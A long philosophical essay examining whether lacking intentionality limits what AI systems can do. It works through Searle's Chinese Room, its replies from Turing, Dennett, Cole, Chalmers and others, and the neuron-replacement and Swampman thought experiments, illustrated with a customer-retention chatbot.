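# Does lacking intentionality limit what AI systems can do?

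## The Chinese Room, intentionality and three senses of "can do"

The Chinese Room is a widely discussed thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined a person who understands no Chinese but gives perfect answers in it by following a computer program by hand. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

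If Searle was right, we can still ask what a machine without understanding would be unable to do. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to handle cancellations. A customer tells it she wants to end her subscription because it costs too much and she hardly uses it, but after ten minutes of conversation she decides to stay. If the chatbot understood nothing she wrote, was it any worse at its job? Should people who think such conversations are manipulative be any less worried? Philosophers have given contradictory answers, partly because they disagree about machines and partly because they mean different things by "can do".

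### The room

Searle had in mind programs like the ones Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader will presumably answer no, although this is not stated in the story. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, and the reader answers yes. Schank's program could give the same answers because it contained a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

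Some people in the field concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how humans understand stories. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank was denying that any computer understands what someone tells it.

To test the claims, Searle imagined himself in the machine's place. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shape, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story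 and questions, the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Retellings often omit the scenario's comparison case, in which the same people also give the man in the room stories and questions in English. He answers these as any English speaker would, and to an outside reader his Chinese answers are just as good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas he knows only which Chinese symbols go with which others. Searle argued that a computer running Schank's program has nothing more than the man has in the Chinese case, so it understands nothing either.

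When Searle (1990) retold the story for a general audience in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he replaced the restaurant stories with baskets of symbols and something closer to free conversation. Someone hands in symbols that mean "What's your favorite color?", and the man consults the rule book and hands back symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green. Schank's programs could not do this, and for a long time no other program could either. In 2001 one critic, Robert Damper, dismissed the scenario as science fiction. His objection is much weaker now that large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, write essays and pass professional examinations.

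### The argument in premises

Searle later set out the reasoning in steps. "Syntax" here means the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols mean.

- Programs are purely syntactic.
- Human minds have semantics.
- Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and does not suffice for it.
- Therefore programs are not the same thing as minds, and do not suffice for them.

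The claim that programs are syntactic is close to a definition. The same program can run on any suitable hardware, and its symbols can stand for whatever the user likes. The claim that minds have semantics is familiar from ordinary thought. When people think about an election, their thoughts are about the election. The argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, which the room supports. Critics have attacked this claim, replying that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, or that a computer with a robot's cameras and limbs would.

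Searle concluded that running the right program would not be enough to make a machine think. This is a narrower claim than the one he is known for. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines and brains think, and he left open whether somebody might build a thinking machine out of silicon. None of his premises concerns the quality of the output. He stipulated that the room gives perfect answers; if the answers were poor, nobody would be tempted to credit it with understanding.

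Searle called the view he was attacking strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for simulating and studying minds. "Strong" describes the claim about understanding, not how capable the program is. A very limited program would have confirmed strong AI if it understood its few restaurant stories, but a chatbot that kept more customers than any human agent would confirm it only if keeping customers proved understanding.

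Some people think that performance proves, or nearly proves, cognitive ability. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing in text. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Turing claimed only that if the judge fails, people have good grounds for saying that the machine thinks. He offered no theory of what thinking is. Searle was arguing against the stronger claim that if an expert cannot distinguish a computer's performance from that of a human with some cognitive ability, the computer has that ability too.

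Behaviourism would justify the bolder rule. Here it means the view that the right behaviour, or the disposition to it, is enough for understanding. On this view, if the chatbot would answer every customer as a good human agent would, it understands customers.

Functionalism requires more than the right behaviour. It defines a mental state by its causal role, whatever material plays that role, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. A functionalist would ask whether complaints about price cause some internal state in the chatbot that leads it to offer a cheaper plan, as the belief that a customer is short of money does in a human agent. Behaviourists and functionalists can disagree about a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. A large enough table would satisfy a behaviourist, but a functionalist could reject it because nothing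 inside it plays the part of a belief. Searle meant the room to refute both views, since the man produces the right behaviour without understanding any Chinese, whichever program he follows.

### Intentionality and consciousness

The man has what Searle called intentionality with respect to English but not with respect to Chinese. Intentionality is a technical term for being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. Despite how it sounds, it does not mean acting on purpose. Beliefs, desires and intentions all have it, but a vague anxiety that isn't about anything does not.

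Sentences have intentionality too, but only in a derived sense. When the chatbot displays "Your plan renews on Friday", those words are about the customer's plan only because people use and read them that way. A state with original intentionality (Searle often wrote "intrinsic") is about something without anyone interpreting it. Searle used the distinction to answer critics who pointed out that the symbols in the room are Chinese and therefore have a meaning. He agreed that they do, but replied that their meaning depends on the minds of the Chinese speakers outside. He held that the intentionality computers appear to have depends in the same way on the people who program and use them.

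So the claim that machines lack intentionality is about original intentionality, and not everyone accepts that this exists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that all intentionality is derived. On his account, we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict what they will do. If he is right, human sales agents have no original intentionality either, and a chatbot can hardly need it to match them.

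Consciousness seems to be different from intentionality. A vague anxiety can be conscious without being about anything, while a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Popular summaries confuse the two. Semafor's *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) described the room as an argument that AI could never be conscious, but Searle's 1980 paper was about understanding and what programs can achieve by themselves.

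Searle later tied intentionality to consciousness. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) defended what he called the Connection Principle, that every unconscious intentional state must in principle be able to become conscious. Two years later, in a passage that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel quotes, he made the "very strong claim" that a being incapable of conscious intentional states has no intentional states at all. Anyone who accepts this claim must settle whether a chatbot could be conscious before concluding that it has beliefs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the original Chinese Room argument does not directly support the later shift to consciousness, and those who reject the link can hold that a program might understand language without experiencing anything.

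### Three senses of "can do"

Searle wrote that the adding machine on his desk had calculating capacities but no intentionality. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that such machines do not literally add, and that people add by using them. Neither disputed what the machines display. "Add" can refer to a result, a way of reaching it, or something that only a creature with a mind does, and "talk a customer out of cancelling" is ambiguous in the same way.

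In the effect sense, which concerns behavioural capacity, a system can do whatever it can bring about, described without mentioning its mental states. The chatbot can keep customers in this sense if, among people who arrive intending to cancel, more are still paying a month later than would have been without the conversation. The company can count these customers without taking a view about meaning. A printed notice offering a discount might also keep some of them.

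The theory of computation gives a general reason to expect a great deal from programs in this sense. In their 1990 reply to Searle in Scientific American, Paul and Patricia Churchland drew on its result that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. If some rule, however complicated, determines a good agent's replies from what the customer writes, then some program can produce the same replies. But this result doesn't show how to find that program, or ensure that it would answer quickly enough to be useful to the customer.

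In the process sense, a system can do something only if it does it in a certain way. Turing wrote a chess program for a person to execute with pencil and paper. Someone who had never heard of chess could follow the instructions and produce good moves in chess notation, and spectators who saw only the board would think they were watching a chess player. Whether that person is playing chess depends on which internal processes "playing" requires.

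Likewise, a human agent may offer the cheaper plan because she understands that the customer is short of money. The chatbot might send the same message because a lookup table contains it, or because the chatbot has a world model, an internal structure it can use to predict how its surroundings (here, the customer) will respond to each thing it might do. If "persuading" means moving someone by understanding her reasons, a system without understanding cannot persuade, but that follows from the definition and has no bearing on the company's sales. The company would want to know whether the process makes a difference to the effects. If the next customer writes that the subscription belonged to her husband, who has just died, perhaps only an agent who grasps what that means will reply acceptably. Or perhaps some other process will do as well, in which case the job does not require understanding.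 Understanding would not then be epiphenomenal (without causal influence on anything else), just as a horse really does pull a cart even if an engine could pull it instead.

The act sense of "can do" covers acts whose description implies a mental state. Lying is an example, since a liar must believe that what she says is false. Many speech acts (things done by saying something, such as asserting, promising or warning) also seem to imply one. Searle wrote about them early on; the death notice in Daily Nous, *John Searle (1932-2025)* (2025), lists a 1969 book called *Speech Acts*. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I promise that next month will be free." If promising takes an intention to bind oneself, and the chatbot has no intentions, then it has not promised the customer anything. She may still stay because of the sentence, and may well expect the company to honour it.

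Four positions on the chatbot follow. Searle holds that a program could match everything a good human agent produces and still understand nothing. Many of his critics, including behaviourists and functionalists, hold that a machine that matched the agent, or did so with the right internal organisation, would understand the customer, so there would be no lack of intentionality to limit it. Others think the lack is real and must show in performance, because some customer will eventually write something that only an agent with understanding could handle. And some hold that the chatbot has not acted at all, even though the customer stays, because nothing without intentionality performs actions.

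## Searle's view that behaviour can be matched without understanding

Searle's position gives the company that runs the chatbot no reason to expect worse results. He accepted weak AI, but this commits him to very little about how well computers perform, since a computer can be useful for research without performing well. An economist, for example, can learn a lot from a model of the economy that predicts badly. Searle's concessions to his critics are more informative about abilities.

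Before publishing the argument, Searle tried it on several people who worked in artificial intelligence, and some of them proposed a more capable machine. One suggestion, from Yale, was to put the computer in a robot that could walk, hammer nails and see through a television camera. Searle accepted the robot for the sake of argument and imagined himself inside it in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. He concluded that the robot moves around but has no intentional states at all.

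Others, at Berkeley and Stanford, imagined a robot that simulated every synapse in a human brain and whose behaviour nobody could tell from a person's. Searle agreed that anyone who met such a robot would find it "irresistible" to credit it with intentionality. He thought they would stop once they learned that a man inside was matching symbols by rule, and would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". But this discovery would not change what the robot does, so a robot hired as a carpenter would still build shelves.

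### What the room takes for granted

The man's Chinese answers are perfect because Searle supposed that they were. For his own purposes this is harmless.

Searle needs only to claim that if a program did answer questions in Chinese like a native speaker, running it would still not be enough for understanding. A proof that no such program is possible would not help defenders of strong AI, since this is the program they expected to understand Chinese.

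Searle's conditional claim about a program that matches human behaviour doesn't establish what machines can do. Robert Damper's complaint is useful on this point. In 2001 he objected that a program able to pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction, and asked what anyone could learn from "such a fanciful conception". This seems weak as an objection to Searle's conclusion about understanding, because we can ask what would follow if a program did something without believing that any program will. As Searle rightly remarked about another of his thought experiments in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), many of the most important thought experiments in philosophy and science are science fiction.

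Damper's complaint does count against citing the room as evidence that a program can do whatever a person does, because Searle simply stipulated that the room's answers were perfect. Someone who doubted in 1980 that computers would ever hold a conversation could have accepted every step of his paper and still doubted it. Language models have since given such a person reasons to change their mind, but those reasons come from observing the models and don't depend on Searle's argument.

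The supposition also covers far more than questions about restaurants, because Searle wanted his conclusion to hold for any conversation. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese room, points out that people outside could then ask "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The rule book's answers must be as consistent as one person's would be, and Searle doesn't indicate how anyone might write such a book.

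The theory of computation does not settle whether anyone could, either. It guarantees a program for any rule-governed function, but the philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that a brain might have basic operations that no standard computer can carry out. One example might be genuine randomness, which computers only imitate. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone knows that a machine could pass the Turing test without drawing on senses and limbs. A customer would be unlikely to notice whether the chatbot's randomness was genuine, and Harnad's question has less force against systems that already converse well. Still, these questions concern which programs are possible, and Searle's supposition does not answer them.

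So the argument neither limits what a program can do nor guarantees any particular level of performance. Some readers find an upper limit in a comparison Searle liked to make. He said that nobody mistakes a computer simulation of the weather for weather, and that it is just as serious a mistake to confuse simulated understanding with understanding. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, and these readers suspect that simulated understanding falls short in some similar way.

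Lacking intentionality might limit what AI systems can do, but Searle's comparison with a simulated storm gives us no reason to think so. The simulation lacks the storm's effects because it produces numbers instead of rain. A chatbot, however, produces sentences, just as a human sales agent does. When it displays "Your plan renews on Friday", the customer learns the date whether or not anything in the machine understood the message.

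### Replacing neurons

The man in Searle's Chinese room works slowly from a rule book, and his procedure may be quite unlike what goes on in a Chinese speaker's head. Other thought experiments start with a person who does understand and change her a little at a time.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a case of matched behaviour without understanding in one of the 27 commentaries published with Searle's paper in 1980. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the cells of your brain are replaced one by one with chips that give the same output for the same input. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would in all likelihood keep speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Other people would still hear words, but to you they would become noises that the circuits caused you to make.

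Pylyshyn meant this as an objection. He thought Searle was treating intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes. Searle had indeed compared it to a chemical product. He wrote that asking whether creatures with a different chemistry could have intentionality was rather like asking whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. Cole adds a variation in which a patient called Otto has artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from inside the Chinese Room. As Otto's disease spreads, Searle takes over more of his brain. Cole supposes that nobody around Otto sees any change, and asks whether Otto himself would notice one and, if so, when.

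Searle was willing to imagine what Pylyshyn described. In his 1992 book, he asks the reader to imagine that she is slowly going blind because her brain is deteriorating. Doctors implant silicon chips in her visual cortex, and her sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until her skull contains only silicon. Searle then describes three things that might have happened to her mind.

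Perhaps she thinks, remembers and sees as before, because the chips have the same power as neurons to produce mental states.

Or her experience shrinks as the chips go in, while her behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to cry out that she is going totally blind, but she hears her voice say, without her control, that she sees a red object. In the end she has no experience left, though she seems fine to everybody else.

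In another version of the thought experiment, the patient keeps her whole mental life but loses her behaviour. The chips maintain her heartbeat and breathing, but she cannot move, and she hears the doctors agree that she is brain dead and that they might as well unplug her. Searle noted that something like this happens to real patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious.

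He drew from these cases what he called "the principle of the independence of consciousness and behavior". The woman whose experience fades shows that behaviour is not sufficient for a mind, and the paralysed woman shows that it is not necessary. In 1980 he was writing about understanding, and here he is writing about consciousness. But he held that only a being capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, so on his view a woman who had permanently lost all consciousness would also have stopped meaning anything.

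Searle thought these cases were conceivable but did not predict that any of them would occur. He called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, including the power to produce a mind. Two years earlier, in Scientific American, he had left that possibility open. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that a computer would lack consciousness because it contained transistors rather than neurons. He wrote that any system that causes consciousness must have whatever causal powers enable brains to cause it, which he regarded as trivially true.

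According to Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, Searle often conceded that, for all he knew, somebody could build a silicon device that perfectly mimicked the input and output of a human brain in real time. (Dennett had doubts about this, because he thought silicon might be too slow.) Searle had no argument either way about whether machines will match human behaviour, and his view of the mind did not require him to show that they won't.

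It is less clear whether the woman's fading experience makes sense as Searle describes it. Cuda (1985) discusses a similar case in which tiny people take over from the neurons of a man called Fred. They always put each remaining neuron into the state it would have been in if none had been removed. If the chips do the same for Searle's patient, then halfway through, each neuron she has left is doing exactly what it would have done if she could still see perfectly well. It is hard to see where her new thought that she is going totally blind could come from.

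Searle could say that the patient's thoughts fade along with her experience, so she never notices anything. This seems consistent, but he would have to drop his description of her as trapped and horrified, which helped a lot to make the case seem conceivable. On either description, she still tells the doctors that she sees a red object.

### The objection from natural selection

If a body can carry on perfectly well without understanding, why does anybody have it? Cole presses this question hard. Searle thinks of real understanding as a biological phenomenon, and presumably it evolved. People can take it for granted that their neighbours have minds, but natural selection works on what organisms do. Cole's objection goes like this:

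- Natural selection can favour a mental capacity only if the capacity makes a difference to behaviour.
- According to Searle, a system that understands nothing could behave in every circumstance exactly as one that understands.
- So understanding makes no difference to behaviour.
- So natural selection could not have favoured understanding.

On Searle's view, understanding would be epiphenomenal, meaning it would have no effect on behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we cannot tell a creature that understands from a perfect imitation, neither could the predators, mates and fellow tribe members that determined which of our ancestors left descendants. Cole imagines a man telling his robot companion how sad it is that the robot understands nothing. The robot replies that an American philosopher proved this long ago and nothing can be done about it, then suggests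 they return to discussing the unreliable narrator in Brontë's novels.

The objection is awkward for Searle because he seems to have only two ways of accepting it. He could say that understanding has no effect on what people do, so that nobody has ever answered a question correctly because she understood it. Or he could withdraw his concession and say that a machine without understanding would behave differently from a person in some situation. People who find it incredible that their own understanding does nothing might take the objection as a reason to think that behaviour cannot be matched without understanding.

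Dennett reached a similar conclusion without mentioning natural selection. He argued that if a silicon device could perfectly mimic the brain's control of the body and still lack a mind, then a human body without a mind could fend for itself just as well as one with a mind. The causal powers that Searle considered all-important have, by his own admission, "no telltale effect on behavior". Dennett therefore asked how Searle had established that organic brains in general produce intentionality. Perhaps, he suggested, only right-handed people have intentionality, and left-handers' brains merely mimic it. Asking left-handers would not settle the matter, because they would say the same things as everyone else.

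Searle has a good answer about left-handers. In his 1992 book he denied that we rely on behaviour alone to credit others with minds. He was sure that his dog was conscious partly because of how it behaved, and partly because he could see that its eyes, ears and skin were much like his own, and he reasoned that similar causes have similar effects. He imagined neurophysiologists finding some feature, x, in the brains of people, monkeys and dogs but not in amoebae. If removing x always made a person unconscious and putting it back restored consciousness, they could settle the cases of snakes and mites by looking for x, which left-handers would presumably have.

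Dennett had also asked about silicon, on which Searle has much less to offer. Searle said that this method gives sufficient conditions for having a mind but not necessary ones, so a machine's lack of x does not show that it lacks a mind. He thought we would need a far richer theory of the brain than we can now imagine to find out what is necessary.

### Birds, jets and idle understanding

One way to resist Cole's conclusion is to treat understanding as a by-product. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, but haemoglobin spread because it carries oxygen, not because of its colour. Similarly, if neurons control behaviour and also happen to produce understanding, then selection for better control would have brought understanding with it. This would explain why we have understanding, but we would still have to accept that it has no effect.

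Searle did not accept that. In the chapter about silicon brains, he separates what mental states are from what they cause. He says that behaviour is irrelevant to whether a conscious state exists, but that consciousness normally mediates between what we perceive and what we do. From an evolutionary point of view, he says, the conscious mind "functions causally to control behavior". He mentions this only in passing and doesn't explain how it fits with his other claims, but an explanation is easy to construct.

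Jets fly with rigid wings and burning fuel, but that doesn't show that flapping does nothing for a sparrow, which would soon come down if it stopped. Nor do jets make it mysterious that flapping evolved, since the sparrow's ancestors were competing with other animals that flew a little worse, not with jets.

The same may be true of understanding. Our ancestors competed with relatives who perhaps understood less and so were slower to take a warning or follow a plan. They did not compete with silicon duplicates that could do equally well without understanding anything. Cole objects that we can't infer that understanding makes no difference to behaviour just because something else could produce the same behaviour. Understanding might account for the whole difference in behaviour between two of our ancestors, even if a perfect imitation of one of us would behave the same way without it.

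Searle tells a story about a factory whose robots are too crude for the more delicate parts of their job. Its engineers learn how to give robots a low level of consciousness, and the conscious robots make finer discriminations and do better work, but they are miserable. The engineers then design a totally unconscious robot that can make all the same discriminations, and the unhappy robots retire. Searle used the story to show that behaviour does not settle whether something is conscious. But the factory had good reason to prefer the conscious robots to the crude ones. Their consciousness helped them do better work, even though the engineers later found a way to do without it.

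I think this is enough to defeat the objection as Cole states it.

Searle's view does not show that understanding affects what people do. We can't test this by removing a person's understanding and leaving everything else unchanged, because nobody knows how to do that. A conscious state may also seem to guide a performance without doing so. Daniel Tammet, who can recite pi to thousands of digits, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that unconscious processes may well produce both the digit and the colour, in which case he would do as well without the colours.

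The comparison with jets also suits some machines better than others. A lookup table or a language model may reach its answers by steps very different from a person's, as a jet flies differently from a sparrow. But the chips in Searle's patient copy her own steps. Each chip receives the inputs its neuron would have received and sends the same outputs. In a manuscript that Dennett quotes, Searle drew a "clear distinction" between the brain's power to produce mental states and its power, with the rest of the nervous system, to turn inputs into outputs. If these are two separate powers, the second seems able to move her muscles without the first. Her understanding would then do nothing to produce her behaviour, just as a sparrow's song does nothing to keep it in the air.

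Searle's best reply is probably that in people, understanding is not separate from the brain processes that produce behaviour. He held that lower-level brain processes cause conscious states, which are higher-level features of the brain. Similarly, a wave adds no force to that of the moving water, but it can still knock over a swimmer, even though a mechanical paddle could do so without a wave. Understanding might move us through neurons in the same way, even if chips could move us without it.

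This gives understanding a causal role, but it also means that parts performing the same functions could replace it entirely, neuron by neuron. Functionalists will ask why a brain full of such parts should not count as understanding too. Searle would answer that performing the same functions is not enough, but he would then be relying on the Chinese Room again rather than on anything about evolution.

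If understanding helps people do things, a machine without it needs something else that serves the same function. The crude robots in Searle's factory had neither consciousness nor a substitute for it, and they did the delicate work badly, so the engineers had to find another design. Searle supposes that they find one, but he doesn't indicate how difficult that would be.

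## The view that matching the behaviour brings understanding with it

In Searle's factory story, the last robots did the delicate work just as well as the conscious robots that retired. Searle stipulates that they were totally unconscious. But if engineers built robots that worked this well, many of his critics would ask why we should deny that they understood their work. Behaviourists would be satisfied if the robots did everything that a worker who understood the job would do. Functionalists would also want to look at how the robots did it. To these critics, it makes little sense to suppose that a machine could match us without understanding anything, so they would see little point in asking what such a machine couldn't do.

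### Turing and other minds

Turing answered an early version of Searle's complaint in the 1950 paper that proposed his test. The year before, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing called this the argument from consciousness. He replied that, taken strictly, it means we can be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, we follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected that most people would rather accept his test than doubt that anyone else has a mind.

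The test can be hard. Examiners use oral questions to find out whether a student has understood something or merely learned it by heart. Turing imagined questioning a machine in this way about a sonnet it had written, which compared someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

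Searle's critics used the same idea against him in the "other minds" reply. They argued that we know other people understand Chinese only from what they say and do, so if a computer says and does the same, we should credit it with understanding too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He thought this must be more than the right output, because the output can exist without the understanding.

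Searle is right that evidence for something is different from the thing itself. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but a theatre's smoke machine produces smoke without fire. But he needs some reason to think that a computer's behaviour is misleading in the same way. If visitors from another planet learned English and chatted with us for a month, we would presumably take them to understand it without scanning their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Searle disregards a computer's behaviour because he knows that its processing is syntactic. However, this counts against the computer only if syntax is not enough for understanding, which is what the Chinese Room argument was supposed to show. So his answer to the other minds reply adds no support to that argument.

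Turing was talking only about grounds for belief, so he left open the possibility that a machine passes every test and understands nothing. Behaviourists rule that possibility out. If the chatbot doesn't understand the customer whose husband has died, they must say that she could write something it would mishandle. On their view, a lack of understanding would always limit what the chatbot can do. But the company that runs it couldn't use this to predict failures, because the company would have to find the failures before it could conclude that the chatbot lacked understanding.

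Functionalists can say that even a machine that converses perfectly understands nothing if it only looks up its replies in a table, like one the philosopher Ned Block imagined. But they often object that Searle's Chinese room argument looks for understanding in the wrong place.

### Who understands Chinese?

The man in the room is part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The Churchlands similarly argued that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain may.

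Versions of this view differ in what they require of a system. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it, which is close to behaviourism. The philosopher Georges Rey required more, and described a system that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals, and translates Chinese into and out of its own internal code. A system might pass the Turing test without doing any of this internally. Rey argued that to explain what his system did, we would have to attribute to it the same states that we attribute to a Chinese speaker.

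Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules, do every step in his head, and converse in Chinese outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of the man. He also found it ridiculous that a person could fail to understand Chinese while "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" understood it.

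A man shuffling paper might be doing what a brain does, ridiculous as that sounds, but so slowly that we don't recognise it. The Churchlands compared this to someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He is in fact making such waves, but much too slowly for anyone to see. Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it will soon be dead. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't decide that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, and Dennett about ability, at least in our example, where a customer won't wait years for an answer about her subscription.

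Searle's story about memorising the rules has a different weakness. He assumes that no part of the man can understand what the man doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland replied that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, even though most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. So a part of the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Some critics concluded that there would be two minds in Searle's head. If someone asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast, and he won't know what it says. David Cole added that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, giving different memories and opinions in each language and denying any knowledge of the other. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, the two can't be the same mind, because one knows Korean and the other doesn't. Neither can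 be Searle's, because he knows neither language.

This is the virtual-mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested when Searle's paper appeared. A running program might create a new mind that is distinct from the computer, much as a video game creates characters who are distinct from the console. Chalmers makes a similar argument about today's chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that we are talking to virtual entities, each tied to one thread of conversation. If a company's chatbot is talking to a thousand customers, on this view there may be a thousand such entities, and only one has been told about the dead husband.

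The physicist Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness. The virtual-mind reply shows that Searle can't rule out a second mind by reporting that he himself understands no Chinese. But it doesn't prove Penrose wrong, because it doesn't establish that such a mind exists.

### The intentional stance

A chess computer illustrates Dennett's answer to how anyone could find out whether the second mind is there. You could try to predict its next move from the physical state of every circuit, but you wouldn't finish before the game ended. You could study its program and work out what its designers built it to do. Or you could do what its opponents do, and assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. You would then work out the best move and expect the computer to make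 it.

Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. It often works for people who know nothing about the program, and we usually predict each other's behaviour the same way. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Philosophers now often call such views interpretivism.

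Searle would reply that a chess computer has only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed about the computer but thought the same was true of people. He argued for this using the example of a vending machine.

When an American quarter drops into a vending machine that accepts them, the machine goes into a certain state, which we can take to mean that a quarter has arrived. If a worthless metal disc triggers that state, the machine has made a mistake. Now suppose a drinks company in Panama adopts the machine to take quarter-balboas, which for some years were minted so that vending machines couldn't tell them from quarters. The same state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

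Most of Dennett's opponents would accept all this about a vending machine, so he imagined a much more capable machine. In his example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep until then in a capsule inside a giant robot. You can't steer it while you sleep, so you design it to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and form alliances with other robots. According to Searle, the robot's intentionality is only derived, because you built it to serve your purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe our own bodies as machines that evolved because they helped our genes survive. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality is derived from yours, then ours is also derived, because it comes from natural selection.

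Searle could reply that natural selection has no mind, so we can't have derived our intentionality from it, and perhaps ours is original after all. Dennett concluded instead that there are no deeper facts about what our thoughts mean, only better and worse interpretations of what they are for. This is hard to believe about one's own thoughts. When the widowed customer thinks about her husband, it doesn't seem to her that the thought is about him only because that is the most useful interpretation for predicting what she will do.

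### Causes, functions and Swampman

Other critics of Searle think that meaning depends on facts independent of interpretation. A photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else. Similarly, according to causal theories of content, our thoughts are about things because of how those things affect us.

The robot reply draws on these theories. The man in the room can't tell what the Chinese word for hamburger means because nothing connects the symbol with hamburgers. Most of us learned the English word partly by seeing and eating hamburgers, and a robot with cameras and arms might do something similar. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, still understanding nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a link which runs through a man with a rule book may be the wrong link, and that its failure doesn't show that every link would fail. Searle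 also objected that accepting the robot reply means giving up the claim that thinking is nothing but symbol manipulation. That is true, but his critics can give up that claim and still hold that a machine could understand.

It is hard to say which causal links determine what a thought is about, because a theory of content has to explain how we can get things wrong. Suppose a woman sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse at dusk. If a thought is about whatever causes it, her thought is about horses-or-cows-at-dusk, and she hasn't made a mistake.

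Fodor's solution was that cows make her think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would make her think it even if cows never did.

Ruth Millikan explained intentionality in terms of functions instead. A heart is for pumping blood, because pumping is why animals have kept their hearts. A state in a frog's brain that makes it snap at small dark objects may be for catching flies, because catching flies is what kept the frog's ancestors alive. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, that state has failed to do what it is for.

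Dretske thought the history had to include learning. A dog learns that the rattle of its lead means a walk. The rattle sets off a brain state that now sends the dog to the door, because that state had accompanied walks in the past. The dog's own history gives this state its content, whereas a vending machine's state gets its function from people. So Dretske could agree with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, without agreeing that only brains, or things with the same powers, can have minds.

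Dretske's view has a strange consequence, which Donald Davidson's Swampman story illustrates. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. Swampman walks to your house, greets your family and complains about the weather. Although its internal states are physically identical to yours, on Dretske's account it has no beliefs because it has learned nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

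A philosopher who explains the mind in terms of information and learning agrees with Searle that two beings could behave exactly alike when only one of them has thoughts about anything, but for a different reason. Searle thinks a program lacks the powers of the brain that produce understanding. The other philosopher thinks Swampman, who has a perfect brain, lacks thoughts only because he has no past.

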